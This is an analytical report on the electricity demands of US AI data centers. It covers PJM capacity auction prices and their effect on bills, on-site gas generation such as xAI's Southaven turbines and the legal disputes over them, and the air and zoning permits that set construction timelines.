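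Forecasts of data centers' share of US electricity also depend on how much everyone else uses. In their central estimate of 11.8 percent, Smith and colleagues assume that US demand apart from data centers will grow by 24 percent from 2024 to 2030, so that total demand rises by about 5 percent a year. The IEA expects total demand to grow by 2 percent a year from 2026 to 2030, with data centers responsible for about half of the growth, according to Axios' *Data centers dominate rising U.S. power demand growth* (2026). If total demand grew at the IEA's slower rate, the same 649 TWh of data-center demand would be about 14 percent of US electricity. The IEA's 2 percent is twice the recent US growth rate but well below the 3.6 percent it expects worldwide.

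Confusing average power draw with reserved grid capacity can throw off a reading of a forecast by a factor of two, because data centers use only about half of the capacity they reserve. Smith and colleagues, for example, translate an average draw of 74 GW into 148 GW of connections. Their forecast doesn't account for any limit on the available power, so it describes what the chips would use if their owners could plug them all in. It can't show whether the grid will be able to supply them.

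Grid operators have to forecast demand even when it is uncertain. The Kleinman Center for Energy Policy's *Planning the Grid in an Age of Uncertain Demand Growth* reports that PJM lowered its growth forecast in January 2026, just after expectations of rapid demand growth had helped push the price in its capacity auction to a record. Customers pay for plants they don't need if the forecast is too high, and the region may run short of electricity if it is too low.

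### How PJM's capacity auction works

A capacity auction pays power plants to be available in a future year, on top of what they earn by selling electricity. Some plants run only in a few very hot or cold weeks and might otherwise close. PJM's latest auction, in July 2026, covered the year from June 2028 to May 2029 and worked like this:

1. PJM forecast the highest demand of the year. PJM's *2028/2029 RPM Base Residual Auction Planning Period Parameters* (2026) put it at 165,954 MW.
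2. It added a reserve of 20 percent, enough to keep expected shortages to one day in ten years.
3. It discounted each plant for breakdowns, bad weather and darkness. The average plant counts for about 78 percent of its rated output, so the target in these discounted megawatts was 156,013 MW.
4. Plant owners offered their capacity at a price. Customers who would cut their demand when asked could make offers too.
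5. PJM accepted the cheapest offers first, up to the point where the next offer cost more than PJM was prepared to pay for additional reserves. All the winners receive the same price per megawatt, however low their own offers were.
6. The winners must be available during the year. PJM collects the cost from the utilities and other companies that supply customers.

A temporary cap and floor kept the price between $175 and $325 per megawatt per day. According to PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026), the price reached the cap and the auction secured 138,318 MW. Utilities that arrange their own capacity added 10,864 MW, but the region was still 6,831 MW short of its target. The price had also reached the cap, then $333.44, in the December 2025 auction (PJM, 2025). That auction fell about 6,500 MW short, the first shortfall since the auctions began in 2007.

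| Delivery year | Price per MW-day | PJM's estimate without the cap | Total at that price | Reserve secured (target) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024/25 | $28.92 | No temporary cap | $2.2 billion | 20.4% (17.7%) |
| 2025/26 | $269.92 | No temporary cap | $14.7 billion | 18.5% (17.8%) |
| 2026/27 | $329.17 | $388.57 | $16.1 billion | 18.9% (18.6%) |
| 2027/28 | $333.44 | $529.80 | $16.4 billion | 14.9% (20.0%) |
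| 2028/29 | $325.00 | $554.72 | $16.4 billion | 14.7% (20.0%) |

PJM expects to run with thinner reserves and a higher risk of blackouts in 2028, but a shortfall does not mean that blackouts will happen. Part of the gap arose because PJM raised its reserve target from 18.6 to 20 percent, though it would have missed the old target by a wide margin too.

The bigger worry is that the high prices have attracted so little new supply. New plants and upgrades contributed only 525 MW in July, while the peak forecast had risen by 1,375 MW. Most of the increase in capacity since December came from better reliability ratings for existing plants and from owners who had previously held plants out of the auction. PJM held the auction only 23 months before the delivery year, instead of the usual three years or more, which left too little time to build a large power plant. PJM's *2027/2028 BRA Reserve Target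 Shortfall Report* also cites the time needed for permits and construction as a cause, and faster paperwork at PJM can't eliminate that delay.

PJM also estimated that without the cap, the price would have been $554.72 in most of the region and the total cost $13.3 billion higher, but the auction would have secured only 77 MW more. The estimate uses the offers owners made with the cap in place, and some might have bid differently without it. A cap may also discourage investors from building plants for later years. But for 2028, the cap probably saved customers a great deal of money while reducing supply only slightly.

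### What capacity costs a data center

A data center that draws 100 MW in the peak hours has to cover about 94 MW of discounted capacity. At $325 per megawatt per day, that costs about $11.2 million a year:

100 MW × 0.94 × $325 × 365 days ≈ $11.2 million

The December price gives almost the same result, about $11.3 million. The bill would have been about $1 million at the 2024/25 price, and it would be $19 million without the cap. Peter Cavan of Unison Energy gives a somewhat lower estimate. He expects the monthly charge for a 10 MW industrial customer to rise from about $6,000 in 2024 to $70,000 in 2028. Utility Dive quotes him telling customers not to expect much change the year after.

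For a 100 MW data center running at full power all year, $11.2 million adds about 1.3 cents to each kilowatt-hour. By Johnston's figures, a data center of that size costs $1.2 billion to $1.5 billion to build, so a year of capacity costs less than 1 percent of that. The same increase in the price of electricity would hurt an aluminum smelter more. The charge depends on demand at peak times, so a data center that can switch to batteries for those few hours could avoid much of it.

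### How the cost reaches households

Households in PJM pay for capacity through their electricity bills. A home that draws 3 kilowatts in the peak hours accounts for about $330 a year in capacity costs at the July price, up from about $30 at the 2024/25 price. Many households will pay less because their utility owns power plants or bought capacity earlier under long contracts. Where suppliers buy at the auction price, customers pay the increase once the delivery year begins or their rates next change.

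Data centers can therefore raise other people's bills even if they pay their own in full. When new demand pushes up the auction price, every buyer pays the higher price for all the capacity it needs. PJM's independent market monitor, Monitoring Analytics, recalculated the auctions without existing and planned data centers. It attributed to them about $23 billion of the $47 billion total for 2025/26 through 2027/28. The calculation includes some data centers that may never open, but customers pay for forecast demand whether or not it arrives.

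National studies have found much less harm. Researchers at Berkeley Lab and the consultancy Brattle reported in 2025 that states with faster growth in demand had tended to have smaller price increases in the preceding years. This is compatible with the market monitor's result. When a grid has spare plants and wires, a new customer helps pay for them, which lowers everyone else's share. Once that capacity is used up, the region has to buy expensive supply to serve the next customer. Much of the country had spare capacity until recently, but PJM has now run out.

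Bills are also rising for reasons unrelated to AI. EIA expects the average residential price to reach 18.2 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2026, up from 16.5 cents in 2024. The Center on Global Energy Policy's *The Effects of Load Growth on Electricity Prices in the United States* lists several causes besides growing demand, including the replacement and strengthening of old grid equipment, storms and wildfires, and natural gas prices. Gas plants set the wholesale price in most hours, and the benchmark gas price was on average 56 percent higher in 2025 than in 2024, according to EIA.

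Kimmelman, the energy investor, went further at the Milken Institute panel in May 2026. He argued that the cost of generating power had fallen and that utilities' spending on wires was driving up bills, while politicians blamed AI. He is right that wires are a large part of the increase in bills, especially in California. But his firm invests in power plants, and his claim about generation does not fit PJM, where the total annual cost of capacity bought at auction has risen more than sevenfold since 2024/25.

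### Making large customers pay

State regulators have begun to approve special tariffs for large loads. Suppose a utility spends $200 million on a substation and lines for a data center and plans to recover the money over 20 years. If the data center closes after five, other customers may have to pay most of the remaining $150 million. A large-load tariff protects them by requiring a long contract, a minimum monthly payment, and often a deposit or exit fee. The utility AEP Ohio, for example, now charges new data centers above 25 MW for at least 85 percent of the power they have reserved, used or not, for up to 12 years. After regulators approved the tariff in 2025, requests fell from about 30 GW to 13 GW, so it also seems to deter speculative requests.

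These tariffs work well for equipment that serves one customer, but they do little about the auction price, because a data center that pays for its own substation still competes with households for the same power plants. Offsetting that effect requires more supply. The America First Policy Institute's *Powering America's Future with Affordable, Reliable Electricity* proposes that large new customers "build, bring, or buy the power they need." In PJM, a 1,000 MW data center would need about 940 MW of discounted capacity, or roughly 1,200 MW of gas plants at the rating PJM uses to set its price cap.

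A duty of this kind shifts the cost to the data center only if the generation is new. If a technology company signs a contract with an existing nuclear plant, it gets a fixed price, but the region has no more power than before. A strict duty to bring new plants may also delay the data center until they are ready, and it may conflict with the legal limits that stopped PJM's earlier plan.

PJM is also preparing a backstop auction, a special purchase of capacity to cover the shortfall. Its existing rules require one after three consecutive auctions that miss the reserve target by more than one percentage point, and there have now been two. The backstop could pay for new plants under long contracts, but its effect on household bills will depend on whether PJM charges the large customers who created the need or spreads the cost across all customers. One market observer quoted by Utility Dive fears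 an "intervention doom loop," in which capped prices discourage construction and each shortage leads to another special purchase.

### Whether power is a hard limit or a cost

In late 2025 the research group Epoch AI argued in *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?* that power is a cost AI companies can afford rather than a hard limit on their growth. One reason is that AI uses only a few percent of American electricity, well below the 12 percent that goes to air conditioning, although data centers' power needs have roughly doubled every year (Epoch AI). An earlier analysis with EPRI found more than 50 GW of American AI capacity plausible by 2030, which would still be only about 5 percent of the country's generating capacity (Epoch AI).

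The stronger reason is the cost of the chips. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, a 100 MW data center running at full load spends $70 million a year on electricity. Suppose its chips cost $3 billion, a plausible sum for recent hardware, and last five or six years. A year without power then wastes $500 million to $600 million of their value. Paying double for electricity over the chips' whole life would cost an extra $350 million to $420 million, so the developer should pay double if that gets the power a year sooner.

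Orbital companies rely on the same willingness to pay, but they compete with both expensive power on the ground and cheap power that arrives late. At Johnston's break-even launch price of $500 per kilogram, launching 100 MW of satellites would cost $750 million, enough to pay double for electricity on the ground for more than ten years. Johnston expects the satellites to save money elsewhere, but a high electricity price alone is a weak reason to move computing to orbit.

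Epoch AI's argument is less convincing over the next two or three years. PJM's estimate of only 77 MW more for an extra $13.3 billion suggests that even much higher prices would add little capacity by 2028. A rich AI company can still get power by outbidding someone else, but that may leave the region just as short. Kimmelman said that utilities and companies with thin margins, such as Walmart, were signing long contracts because they feared that AI companies would crowd them out. Lucy Heintz of the investment firm Actis told the same panel that gas turbines had tripled in price and took five years to arrive.

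Over a longer period, supply and demand should both adjust to the shortage. Karl Kuchel of Macquarie Asset Management warned the panel against assuming that it would last, since chips and cooling will become more efficient and data centers may accept less reliable power. Efficiency may help less than he hopes, because cheaper prompts encourage people to use many more of them. S&P Global reports that Google cut the energy used by a Gemini prompt 33-fold in a year. Other uses could also absorb new supply, since Kuchel pointed out that American electricity use would be rising even without AI.

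The shortage also varies widely by region. Texas accounts for about 30 GW of the 86 GW of new capacity that developers planned for 2026, mostly solar panels and batteries. PJM's auction results are a poor guide to supply in Texas, and a data-center developer who can choose between states has more options than one who must build in Virginia. The large number of connection requests in Texas suggests that many developers are looking there.

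## Building power on site and other ways round the grid

A developer who generates electricity next to the servers doesn't have to wait for a grid connection or new power plants elsewhere. The industry calls this on-site or behind-the-meter power, because the electricity never passes through the utility's meter. Some developers use it until their grid connection is ready and then keep the generators as backup, while others plan to stay off the grid permanently.

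Before 2024 hardly anyone ran a large data center this way. By September 2026, developers had placed firm orders for 75 GW of on-site generating equipment for AI, about 20 GW of it in the second quarter, according to Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?* By comparison, American data centers drew about 22 GW on average in 2024. But Holbrook and colleagues expect only about 3 GW of American computing capacity to run on such plants by the end of 2026, so most of this equipment has yet to be tested in use. They write for SemiAnalysis, a research firm that predicted the boom early and sells data about it.

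### How a campus makes its own electricity

Nearly all on-site power comes from natural gas delivered by pipeline. A small gas turbine is essentially a jet engine that turns a generator. A gas engine works like a car engine, but an 11 MW model can be 14 meters long. Fuel cells turn gas into electricity through a chemical reaction instead of burning it. They still give off carbon dioxide, but very little of the pollution that causes smog.

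An on-site power plant needs more capacity than the data center uses, because machines break down and need servicing. *How AI Labs Are Solving the Power Crisis* (Pandey, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel, 2025) gives the example of a data center that needs 200 MW and buys 26 engines of 11 MW each, for a total of 286 MW. Twenty-three engines run at about 80 percent of full power, so the other running engines can make up the loss if one fails, and three are spare.

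Most sites also need batteries, because power demand from AI training fluctuates faster than a turbine can follow. Elon Musk's company xAI saw demand swing by 10 to 20 MW several times a second at its first Memphis data center. Such swings can wear out a turbine's shaft, so xAI installed 150 MW of Tesla batteries to absorb them. Such batteries usually last two to four hours at full output, so they can't replace the generators.

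Solar panels can replace most of the gas if the developer has enough land. Panels average a quarter of their rated output, so a steady 100 MW takes at least 400 MW of panels, on 2,000 acres or more, and enough batteries to last the night. In December 2024 researchers at Stripe, Paces and Scale Microgrids estimated that an off-grid site in the American Southwest could get 90 percent of its electricity from solar, with gas as backup, for about 11 cents per kilowatt-hour. They estimated 8.6 cents for gas turbines alone. A solar site burns much less gas and is easier to permit, but without spinning generators it is harder to protect from short circuits. Ordinary circuit breakers need a surge of current to detect a short circuit, and batteries and panels supply only a small one. Google's largest solar and battery sites remain connected to the grid.

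The delivery times for gas equipment in this table come from Pandey and colleagues and from Holbrook and colleagues. The gas costs are rough calculations from purchase prices, typical fuel use, and typical maintenance. They assume gas at $4 per million BTU, 40 percent spare capacity, and a 10 percent return over 15 years.

| Source of power | Time to deliver and install | Rough cost per kWh | Main limit |
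|---|---|---|---|
| Small gas turbines (5–60 MW each) | 12–36 months, then a few weeks; much faster if rented | 8–10 cents | Busy factories, air pollution |
| Gas engines (0.5–20 MW each) | 15–24 months, then up to 10 months for the larger ones | 8–10 cents | Hundreds of machines to maintain |
| Fuel cells | Weeks to install once built | 10–13 cents | Purchase price; cells last 5–6 years |
| Large gas plants (400 MW or more) | First free orders after 2030, then 24–30 months | 7–9 cents | The turbine backlog |
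| Solar and batteries with gas backup | About 2 years | About 11 cents | Land |

A developer who needs small turbines for only five years, until the grid connection arrives, has to recover their price faster. That raises the cost of power to about 12 cents per kilowatt-hour, unless the turbines can be resold or kept as backup. A 100 MW data center would pay about $35 million a year more at that rate than for grid power at 8 cents. Leaving its chips idle for a year for lack of power would cost more than ten times as much.

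### The backlog for large turbines

Large gas plants are the most efficient, because they use the exhaust heat of one turbine to drive another. Utilities want them too. GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi Power dominate the turbine market. At the end of 2025 they were taking orders for delivery in 2028 and 2029, but by September 2026 the earliest delivery slots still open were after 2030. GE Vernova alone ended 2025 with 83 GW of orders and reservations, about three and a half years of production at the 24 GW a year it has promised to reach. A developer who ordered a large turbine at the end of 2026 could easily wait until 2033 for the finished plant.

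Turbine manufacturers have been slow to expand because they remember earlier busts. Pandey and colleagues note that GE shipped more than 60 GW of turbines in 2001, just before orders collapsed, and that its output fell below 10 GW a year at its low point between 2017 and 2022. Blades are another bottleneck, because four Western firms make most of them and also supply jet-engine makers.

The turbine shortage has attracted speculators, as the grid queue has. Some put down deposits on turbines without having a site for them, then sell their place in line. In one public case, a buyer paid 16 percent more than the original price for earlier delivery, or 46 percent more with all costs included.

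Other developers avoid the backlog by buying almost any other kind of gas-fired generator. Meta's plant near New Albany, Ohio, combines 30 machines of four models to supply 200 MW. OpenAI's campus in Shackelford County, Texas, will run on more than 500 engines of 4.25 MW each. Cleanview's *Bypassing the Grid* describes a developer who couldn't get enough conventional turbines and placed a $1.25 billion order with Boom Supersonic, an aircraft company that had never sold a generator.

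Utilities buy few small engines, so AI developers face less competition for them than for large turbines, and the engine makers are expanding faster. One of them, INNIO, made 3.5 GW of engines in 2025 and plans to make about 10 GW a year by 2030. Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues (2026) wrote in June that getting round the shortage of large turbines had proved "far easier than many had feared." They expect on-site plants to power more than half of the data centers added each year in the United States by 2028.

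Even with smaller machines, an on-site plant needs transformers and switchgear, which are in short supply everywhere, and an air permit, which can take a year or more. It also needs a gas supply. Oracle's Project Jupiter in New Mexico, planned at 2.45 GW, was supposed to get its pipeline in August 2026, but the date passed before the pipeline company had an approved route. The pipeline company now promises gas by February 2027, but Holbrook and colleagues expect it in April or May.

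The plant also costs about $5 billion per gigawatt of computing, and much of that is due early. Lenders want to see a customer before they commit, but customers want a credible date, which the developer can't give without paying deposits on the equipment.

### How xAI powered Colossus

xAI did more than any other company to show that this approach could work. It announced its first Memphis data center, Colossus, in June 2024. To avoid waiting for the grid, it rented 16 MW turbines that trucks could deliver, along with 34 mobile gas engines from another supplier. According to Tom's Hardware, Colossus started up in July 2024, and its 150 MW substation first delivered power in November. The generators therefore saved about four months, which is a short time compared with the waits in crowded markets.

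Colossus 2 is a better test because it needed far more power. In March 2025 the local chamber of commerce announced a site for it in Memphis, just north of the Mississippi border. In July an xAI affiliate bought a former power-plant site across the border in Southaven, Mississippi. The company burns gas there and sends the electricity to Tennessee. Mississippi's environmental regulator told xAI that turbines on trailers needed no air permit if they stayed for less than 12 months.

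xAI had 18 turbines running in Southaven that summer and 57 by June 2026, according to Route Fifty's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk’s xAI in Southaven lawsuit* (2026). By July regulators had counted 69. The plant's capacity was then about 1,775 MW, which rivals the largest power plants in the state (Gaffney, in *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI’s Colossus*). The company had built it within a year of buying the land. Even a grid connection that needed no new power line would probably have taken longer.

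SpaceX has kept up this pace since it took over xAI. *Elon Is Doing It Again* (Knuhtsen, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel, 2026) reports that one new building at the site took about five months. It also reports that SpaceX is installing 5.9 gigawatt-hours of batteries there, enough to supply about 370 MW through a 16-hour winter night.

### The dispute over the turbines

The trouble over permits began at the first site, Colossus. *Inside Memphis’ fight against xAI* gives a detailed timeline from the viewpoint of xAI's opponents. It comes from the Southern Environmental Law Center (SELC), which represents the civil rights organization NAACP against the company. In April 2025, SELC's aerial photographs showed 35 turbines at the site, though xAI had applied for a permit for only 15. Thermal images later that month showed more than 30 running. After the NAACP threatened to sue in June, xAI removed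 the turbines its application didn't cover, and in July the county approved the other 15.

In Southaven, neighbors began complaining about the noise in November 2025. Gaffney compares it to a plane that is always taking off and never leaves, and reports that a $7 million sound wall does little to muffle it. In January 2026 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) stated that even portable turbines need permits. xAI applied that month for a permanent 1.2 GW plant with 41 turbines. Mississippi approved it on March 10, three weeks after a public hearing. SELC says nobody at the hearing spoke in favor. The NAACP and two local groups have appealed the approval.

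In April the NAACP also sued in federal court over the temporary turbines. At the time, it counted at least 27, with a total capacity of at least 495 MW. *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn’t Harm Our Communities*, by Earthjustice, which also represents the NAACP, says these turbines could emit more than 1,700 tons of smog-forming nitrogen oxides and 19 tons of cancer-causing formaldehyde a year. Those figures are potential emissions, not measurements, and the fleet has since more than doubled.

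The federal government sided with xAI in June, when the Justice Department asked the court to dismiss the case and the Defense Department said the data center was critical to national security (DiGangi (2026), *DOJ intervenes on behalf of xAI in data center gas turbine lawsuit*). In October xAI told an appeals court that the American military was relying on its Grok model to select targets in an ongoing conflict, according to Bot Mutiny's *xAI Tells Court Military Uses Grok for Targeting* (2026).

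On October 19, Judge Debra Brown rejected the Justice Department's attempt to end the case, and on October 30 she denied xAI's motion to dismiss it. She ruled that the turbines are not exempt as "mobile sources," and that the court didn't have to follow the state regulator's view (Stan (2026), in *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*). The case can now go ahead, but she has not yet decided whether xAI broke the law.

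In July the company agreed with Mississippi's regulator to remove all 69 temporary turbines (Nguyen (2026), *SpaceXAI to remove 69 temporary turbines at Southaven facility by 2027*). It expects this to take a year. By the end of August it had switched off 11 (Bennett (2026), *SpaceXAI says 11 turbines shut down at Southaven facility*). If it keeps to the schedule, the site will have had temporary turbines for about two years.

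The NAACP is asking for penalties of up to $124,426 a day for each violation. If the court treated each of the 27 turbines as a separate violation for a full year, the maximum would be about $1.2 billion. More turbines or a longer period would raise the maximum, but courts seldom impose it.

### What Anthropic pays to use the sites

Even that sum is slightly less than one customer is due to pay SpaceX in a single month. In May 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models and competes with xAI, agreed to rent computing capacity at Colossus and Colossus 2. The price is $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with lower fees in May and June 2026 while the capacity was phased in, according to the SpaceX prospectus (quoted in Willison, 2026). The contract is worth nearly $45 billion in total (Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026)), but either side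 can end it with 90 days' notice, so Anthropic is committed to only about $3.75 billion at any time.

To skeptics of orbital computing, Colossus shows that a company with enough money can build data centers quickly on the ground. When the grid couldn't supply Colossus 2 in time, xAI built a 1,775 MW power plant within a year, and a competitor now pays $15 billion a year for part of the computing at the two sites. SpaceX seems to have drawn the same conclusion. Knuhtsen and colleagues report that it plans to add about 13 GW of data centers on the ground in 2027, and they found 3.6 GW already under construction. SpaceX still plans its first orbital data centers as tests.

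Advocates of orbit can reply that xAI achieved this speed by harming its neighbors, with the help of an exemption that a federal judge has now rejected, and that satellites wouldn't disturb anyone's sleep in Southaven. Musk hinted at this argument in November, as Democrats were winning the midterm elections and many successful candidates favored tighter rules for data centers. "Data centers in space looking pretty appealing right now," he wrote, in a post quoted by Heatmap's *The People Who Want Data Centers … in Space!* (2026).

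The xAI case supports the skeptics more than the advocates. Mississippi approved the permanent plant less than two months after the company applied. If xAI had applied when it bought the land and waited for the permit, Colossus 2 might have opened months later, rather than years. Much of the legal conflict therefore came from trying to save those few months. The turbines would still have been noisy with a permit, however, and other states may take much longer to grant one.

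So far the opposition hasn't stopped SpaceX from expanding there. Musk announced two more data centers at Southaven in late October (Harress (2026), in *Two more SpaceXAI data centers planned for Southaven*), and he is trying to buy hundreds of nearby homes, partly to reduce complaints about noise.

### Data centers at sea and solar power from orbit

Developers also hope to get away from neighbors by building at sea. Heatmap describes the middle of the ocean and low Earth orbit as the two leading candidates for such sites. Seawater can cool the servers, and a ship can reach them for repairs. In 2018 Microsoft sank a sealed container with more than 800 servers off the Orkney Islands in Scotland. When it raised the container two years later, the servers had failed about one-eighth as often as similar ones on land. Microsoft never turned the experiment into a business.

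Electricity is harder to provide at sea than cooling. A cable from shore would put the project back in the grid queue, so a project can avoid it only by generating its own power from wind or waves. A Chinese company has built the first part of a planned 24 MW undersea data center near Shanghai, supplied largely by offshore wind. That capacity is useful for running trained models but far below that of a large AI campus.

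Another proposal is to leave the computers on the ground and send them solar power from orbit. In April 2026 Meta signed an agreement for up to 1 GW with the startup Overview Energy, which plans to collect sunlight in a high orbit and beam it down as infrared light to ordinary solar farms. The farms could then produce electricity at night. Overview aims to run a first test in orbit in 2028 and supply commercial power from 2030.

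With beamed power, the chips would stay where technicians can reach them, but much of the energy would be lost on the way down. It also wouldn't help a data center that lacks a grid connection, unless the solar farm is next door, because it adds electricity but no wires to carry it.

### Which projects can avoid the wait

A project of up to about 50 MW can avoid the grid wherever it can get gas and an air permit. VoltaGrid, which rents out and operates gas engines, has supplied 50 MW in San Antonio from machines of about 3 MW each. Starcloud faces its most direct competition at this size, because small sites can also handle inference.

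A developer who needs about 100 to 500 MW and orders engines or small turbines at the end of 2026 could reasonably expect power in 2029, perhaps sooner with fuel cells or rented machines. The cloud company Nebius has chosen fuel cells for a 328 MW plant because they are quick to install and easier to permit. Starship may be carrying commercial payloads by 2029, but it would take 30 launches at 10 MW each to match a 300 MW site, so orbit would probably save no time for projects of this size.

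Building on Earth is hardest at a gigawatt or more, because fewer companies have the money and the project may depend on a single pipeline. Even so, Colossus 2 has already passed a gigawatt, and the Shackelford campus, with a planned 1.4 GW of computing, was about to start operating in September. There is not yet an orbital alternative to training campuses of this size.

The case for on-site power may depend more on a data center's location than on its size. Texas has cheap gas and lets developers build their own pipelines within the state, so a company that can go there has little reason to wait seven years for a grid connection. Gas costs far more in Britain, and a data center that has to be close to customers in London may have no room for a power plant. Even so, the rise in British applications for gas connections suggests that some developers think on-site generation is worth the price.

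## Which permits a data center needs and where they cause delay

A data center with its own generators can have electricity in two or three years, and the slowest step may then be a county vote or an air permit. In a survey cited in Foley & Lardner's *AI, Energy, and the Future of Data Centers*, 53 percent of developers called permitting the top obstacle, and 48 percent of all respondents said deals most often break down at that stage. Yet the law firm also reports that most of the industry considers energy "far and away the number one obstacle." These findings may differ because a refused permit can end a project, while a late grid connection usually only delays it.

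### One project's approvals

The table lists the approvals a developer may need to build a 200 MW data center with its own gas plant on American farmland. They are roughly in order, though the developer can apply for many of them at the same time. The times are rough estimates for a project without determined opponents.

| Approval | Who decides | Test | Usual time | Who can challenge it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
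| Rezoning | Elected county board or city council | Whether the new use suits the area and its land-use plan | 6–12 months | Neighbors, in state court; in some places voters, by referendum |
| Site plan | Planning staff or commission | Whether the layout meets written rules on height, noise, roads and drainage | 3–9 months | The developer and, in many states, close neighbors |
| Building permit | Local building officials | Building, fire and electrical codes | 1–4 months, often in stages | Mainly the developer |
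| Air permit | State or local air agency | Whether emissions and pollution controls meet the rules | 2–9 months (minor source), 12–18 months (major source) | The developer and affected residents |
| Wetlands permit | Army Corps of Engineers | Whether the project avoids needless damage | About 2 months for small impacts, a year or more for large ones | The developer and affected people, in federal court |
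| Environmental review | The agency making the underlying decision | Whether it has studied the effects properly | Weeks if exempt, otherwise 1–2 years | Affected people, in court |
| New power line | State utility commission | Whether the line is needed and the route is reasonable | 1–2 years | Landowners and others who took part |

Rezoning carries the most risk. Rules for farmland rarely allow a data center, and board members can refuse to change them for almost any sensible reason. Planning staff, however, generally have to approve a site plan that meets the written rules. A developer can therefore avoid a rezoning vote by buying land where the zoning already allows data centers. Texas counties mostly have no zoning power, so a site outside city limits there may not need rezoning.

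A developer who buys water from a city needs a contract with the utility, and one who drills wells may need a state permit. Filling in wetlands requires a federal permit under the Clean Water Act, but a general permit usually covers a project that destroys less than half an acre. Developers can often stay below that limit by moving a building or a road.

Federal environmental review applies only to decisions by federal agencies, so a data center built on private land without federal money may need no review, or only a short one for its wetlands permit. California, New York and some other states have their own review laws, which also cover local decisions such as rezoning and give opponents another way to sue.

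*Trump Administration Seeks to Streamline Federal Permitting for Data Centers*, by lawyers at Greenberg Traurig, calls the federal and state requirements "dizzying." But the number of permits is a poor guide to the delay, because most of the applications can proceed at the same time.

### When a faster permit saves no time

A project's critical path is the chain of dependent steps that takes longest, and the project opens earlier only if something on that chain gets faster. Suppose zoning takes 12 months and construction another 18, while the grid connection takes 60 months and starts at the same time as zoning. The building is finished after 30 months and then has no power for another 30. If the county cuts zoning to three months, the developer finishes the building nine months earlier but still opens in month 60.

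On-site power that is ready in 24 months changes the result:

| Case | Building ready | Power ready | Opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid power, 12-month zoning | Month 30 | Month 60 | Month 60 |
| Grid power, 3-month zoning | Month 21 | Month 60 | Month 60 |
| On-site power, 12-month zoning | Month 30 | Month 24 | Month 30 |
| On-site power, 3-month zoning | Month 21 | Month 24 | Month 24 |
| On-site power a year late because of its air permit, 3-month zoning | Month 21 | Month 36 | Month 36 |

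With on-site power, faster zoning brings the opening forward by six months rather than the full nine, because the generators then become the slowest part. If an air permit delays the generators by a year, faster zoning saves no time.

According to Space Daily, Kao Data's campus in Harlow already has land and planning permission, so it resembles the first two rows. Planning reform cannot make the site open sooner unless it also brings forward the 2037 power date.

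The steps sometimes depend on each other. Britain's readiness test for grid connections covers planning, so a slow planning decision can also delay the connection.

The example also shows why avoiding permits on Earth is a limited argument for orbit. A satellite needs licenses instead of rezoning and an air permit, but where a grid connection takes five years, permits on Earth usually add little to the wait. Permits matter most where the developer already has a quick source of power, but the whole project may then take only two or three years.

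### Minor and major sources of air pollution

Under the Clean Air Act's New Source Review program, a company needs a permit before it builds a significant new source of air pollution. A data center that relies on the grid needs one mainly for its diesel backup generators, which seldom run. Gas turbines or engines that run all year emit far more, so the wait for an air permit can determine when an on-site power plant opens.

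The rules are much stricter for major sources than for minor ones. In areas with clean air, most plants count as major at 250 tons a year of a single pollutant, but some types, including large steam power plants, do at 100 tons. In smoggy areas, the threshold for nitrogen oxides ranges from 10 to 100 tons a year. Regulators count what a plant could emit if it ran at full power all year, unless its permit sets an enforceable limit on hours, fuel or emissions.

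Better pollution controls can save a mid-sized project months of permitting, but a gigawatt plant usually needs the slower permit for major sources. Earthjustice estimates that the temporary turbines at Southaven, which total 495 MW, could emit 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides, or about 340 tons per 100 MW. At that rate, even a 100 MW plant would be a major source in an area with clean air. A catalyst that removed 90 percent of the pollution would cut the plant's emissions to about 34 tons and could make it a minor source, even where the threshold is 50 tons. A 1,000 MW plant with the same catalyst would emit about 340 tons and still be a major source.

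For a minor source, the state mainly checks that the plant will meet its emission limits and won't push local air pollution above national standards. A major source in a clean area has to use the best pollution controls available at a reasonable cost, and the developer has to model how the emissions will spread. In a polluted area, the controls must be stricter, and the developer has to pay for pollution cuts elsewhere to offset the new emissions. The law gives the agency one year to decide on a major-source permit in a clean area, but the year starts only when the application is complete. A willing state can be much quicker, as Mississippi was with the permanent plant at Southaven.

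Developers have an incentive to keep emissions just below the major-source threshold. One Texas permit for VoltaGrid allows 49.97 tons of nitrogen oxides a year in an area where 50 tons makes a source major, according to Harder (2026), in *Trump moves to ease environmental rules for data centers*. In July 2026 three advocacy groups gave notice that they intended to sue, alleging that companies are dividing or limiting projects to avoid tougher controls and public review.

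A company may accept a binding limit of 49.97 tons to remain a minor source, and the limit does keep pollution down. It is harder to decide whether the engines should be counted together with other equipment on or near the site. Regulators generally add up emissions from neighboring equipment if one company controls it all and it belongs to the same industry. If different companies own the data center and the power plant, they can argue that the two are separate sources.

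Major sources also need an operating permit, which EPA has up to 45 days to review. EPA now encourages its regional offices to finish sooner when a state asks, according to Gibson Dunn's *EPA Continues Push to Streamline Clean Air Act Major Source Permitting Process*. Even if EPA finishes early, the public's 60 days to petition against the permit start after the full 45 days.

### Building before the air permit arrives

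EPA rules have long barred developers from starting permanent work on a major source of air pollution before they have an air permit. According to Bloomberg Law's *EPA Seeks to Loosen Air Permitting to Speed Up Data Centers* (2026), the ban covers supports, foundations and underground pipes for equipment that pollutes. Developers were less sure whether it covered the rest of the site. If regulators treated a server hall and its generators as one project, pouring the hall's foundations before the permit was issued could break the law.

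On September 2, 2025, EPA issued guidance that lets developers build the foundations, steel frame and outer walls while they wait for an air permit. They still can't install generators or the foundations and pipes that serve them. Jackson Walker's *EPA Launches Clean Air Act Resource Hub for Data Center Developers* estimates that the guidance could take months off a schedule.

The earlier example supports that estimate if the air permit is slow. Suppose zoning takes 12 months and the air permit takes 18, both starting on the same day. The building is ready in month 36 if construction has to wait for the air permit, or in month 30 if construction can begin after zoning. The guidance saves six months in this case, but it would save nothing if the air permit arrived within the first year.

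In May 2026 EPA proposed to write this approach into its regulations and widen it. Under the proposal, developers could also build some cement pads, wiring, piping and support structures that don't themselves emit anything (EPA 2026). The agency had hoped to finish the rule by September, but Harder still listed it as a proposal on September 10.

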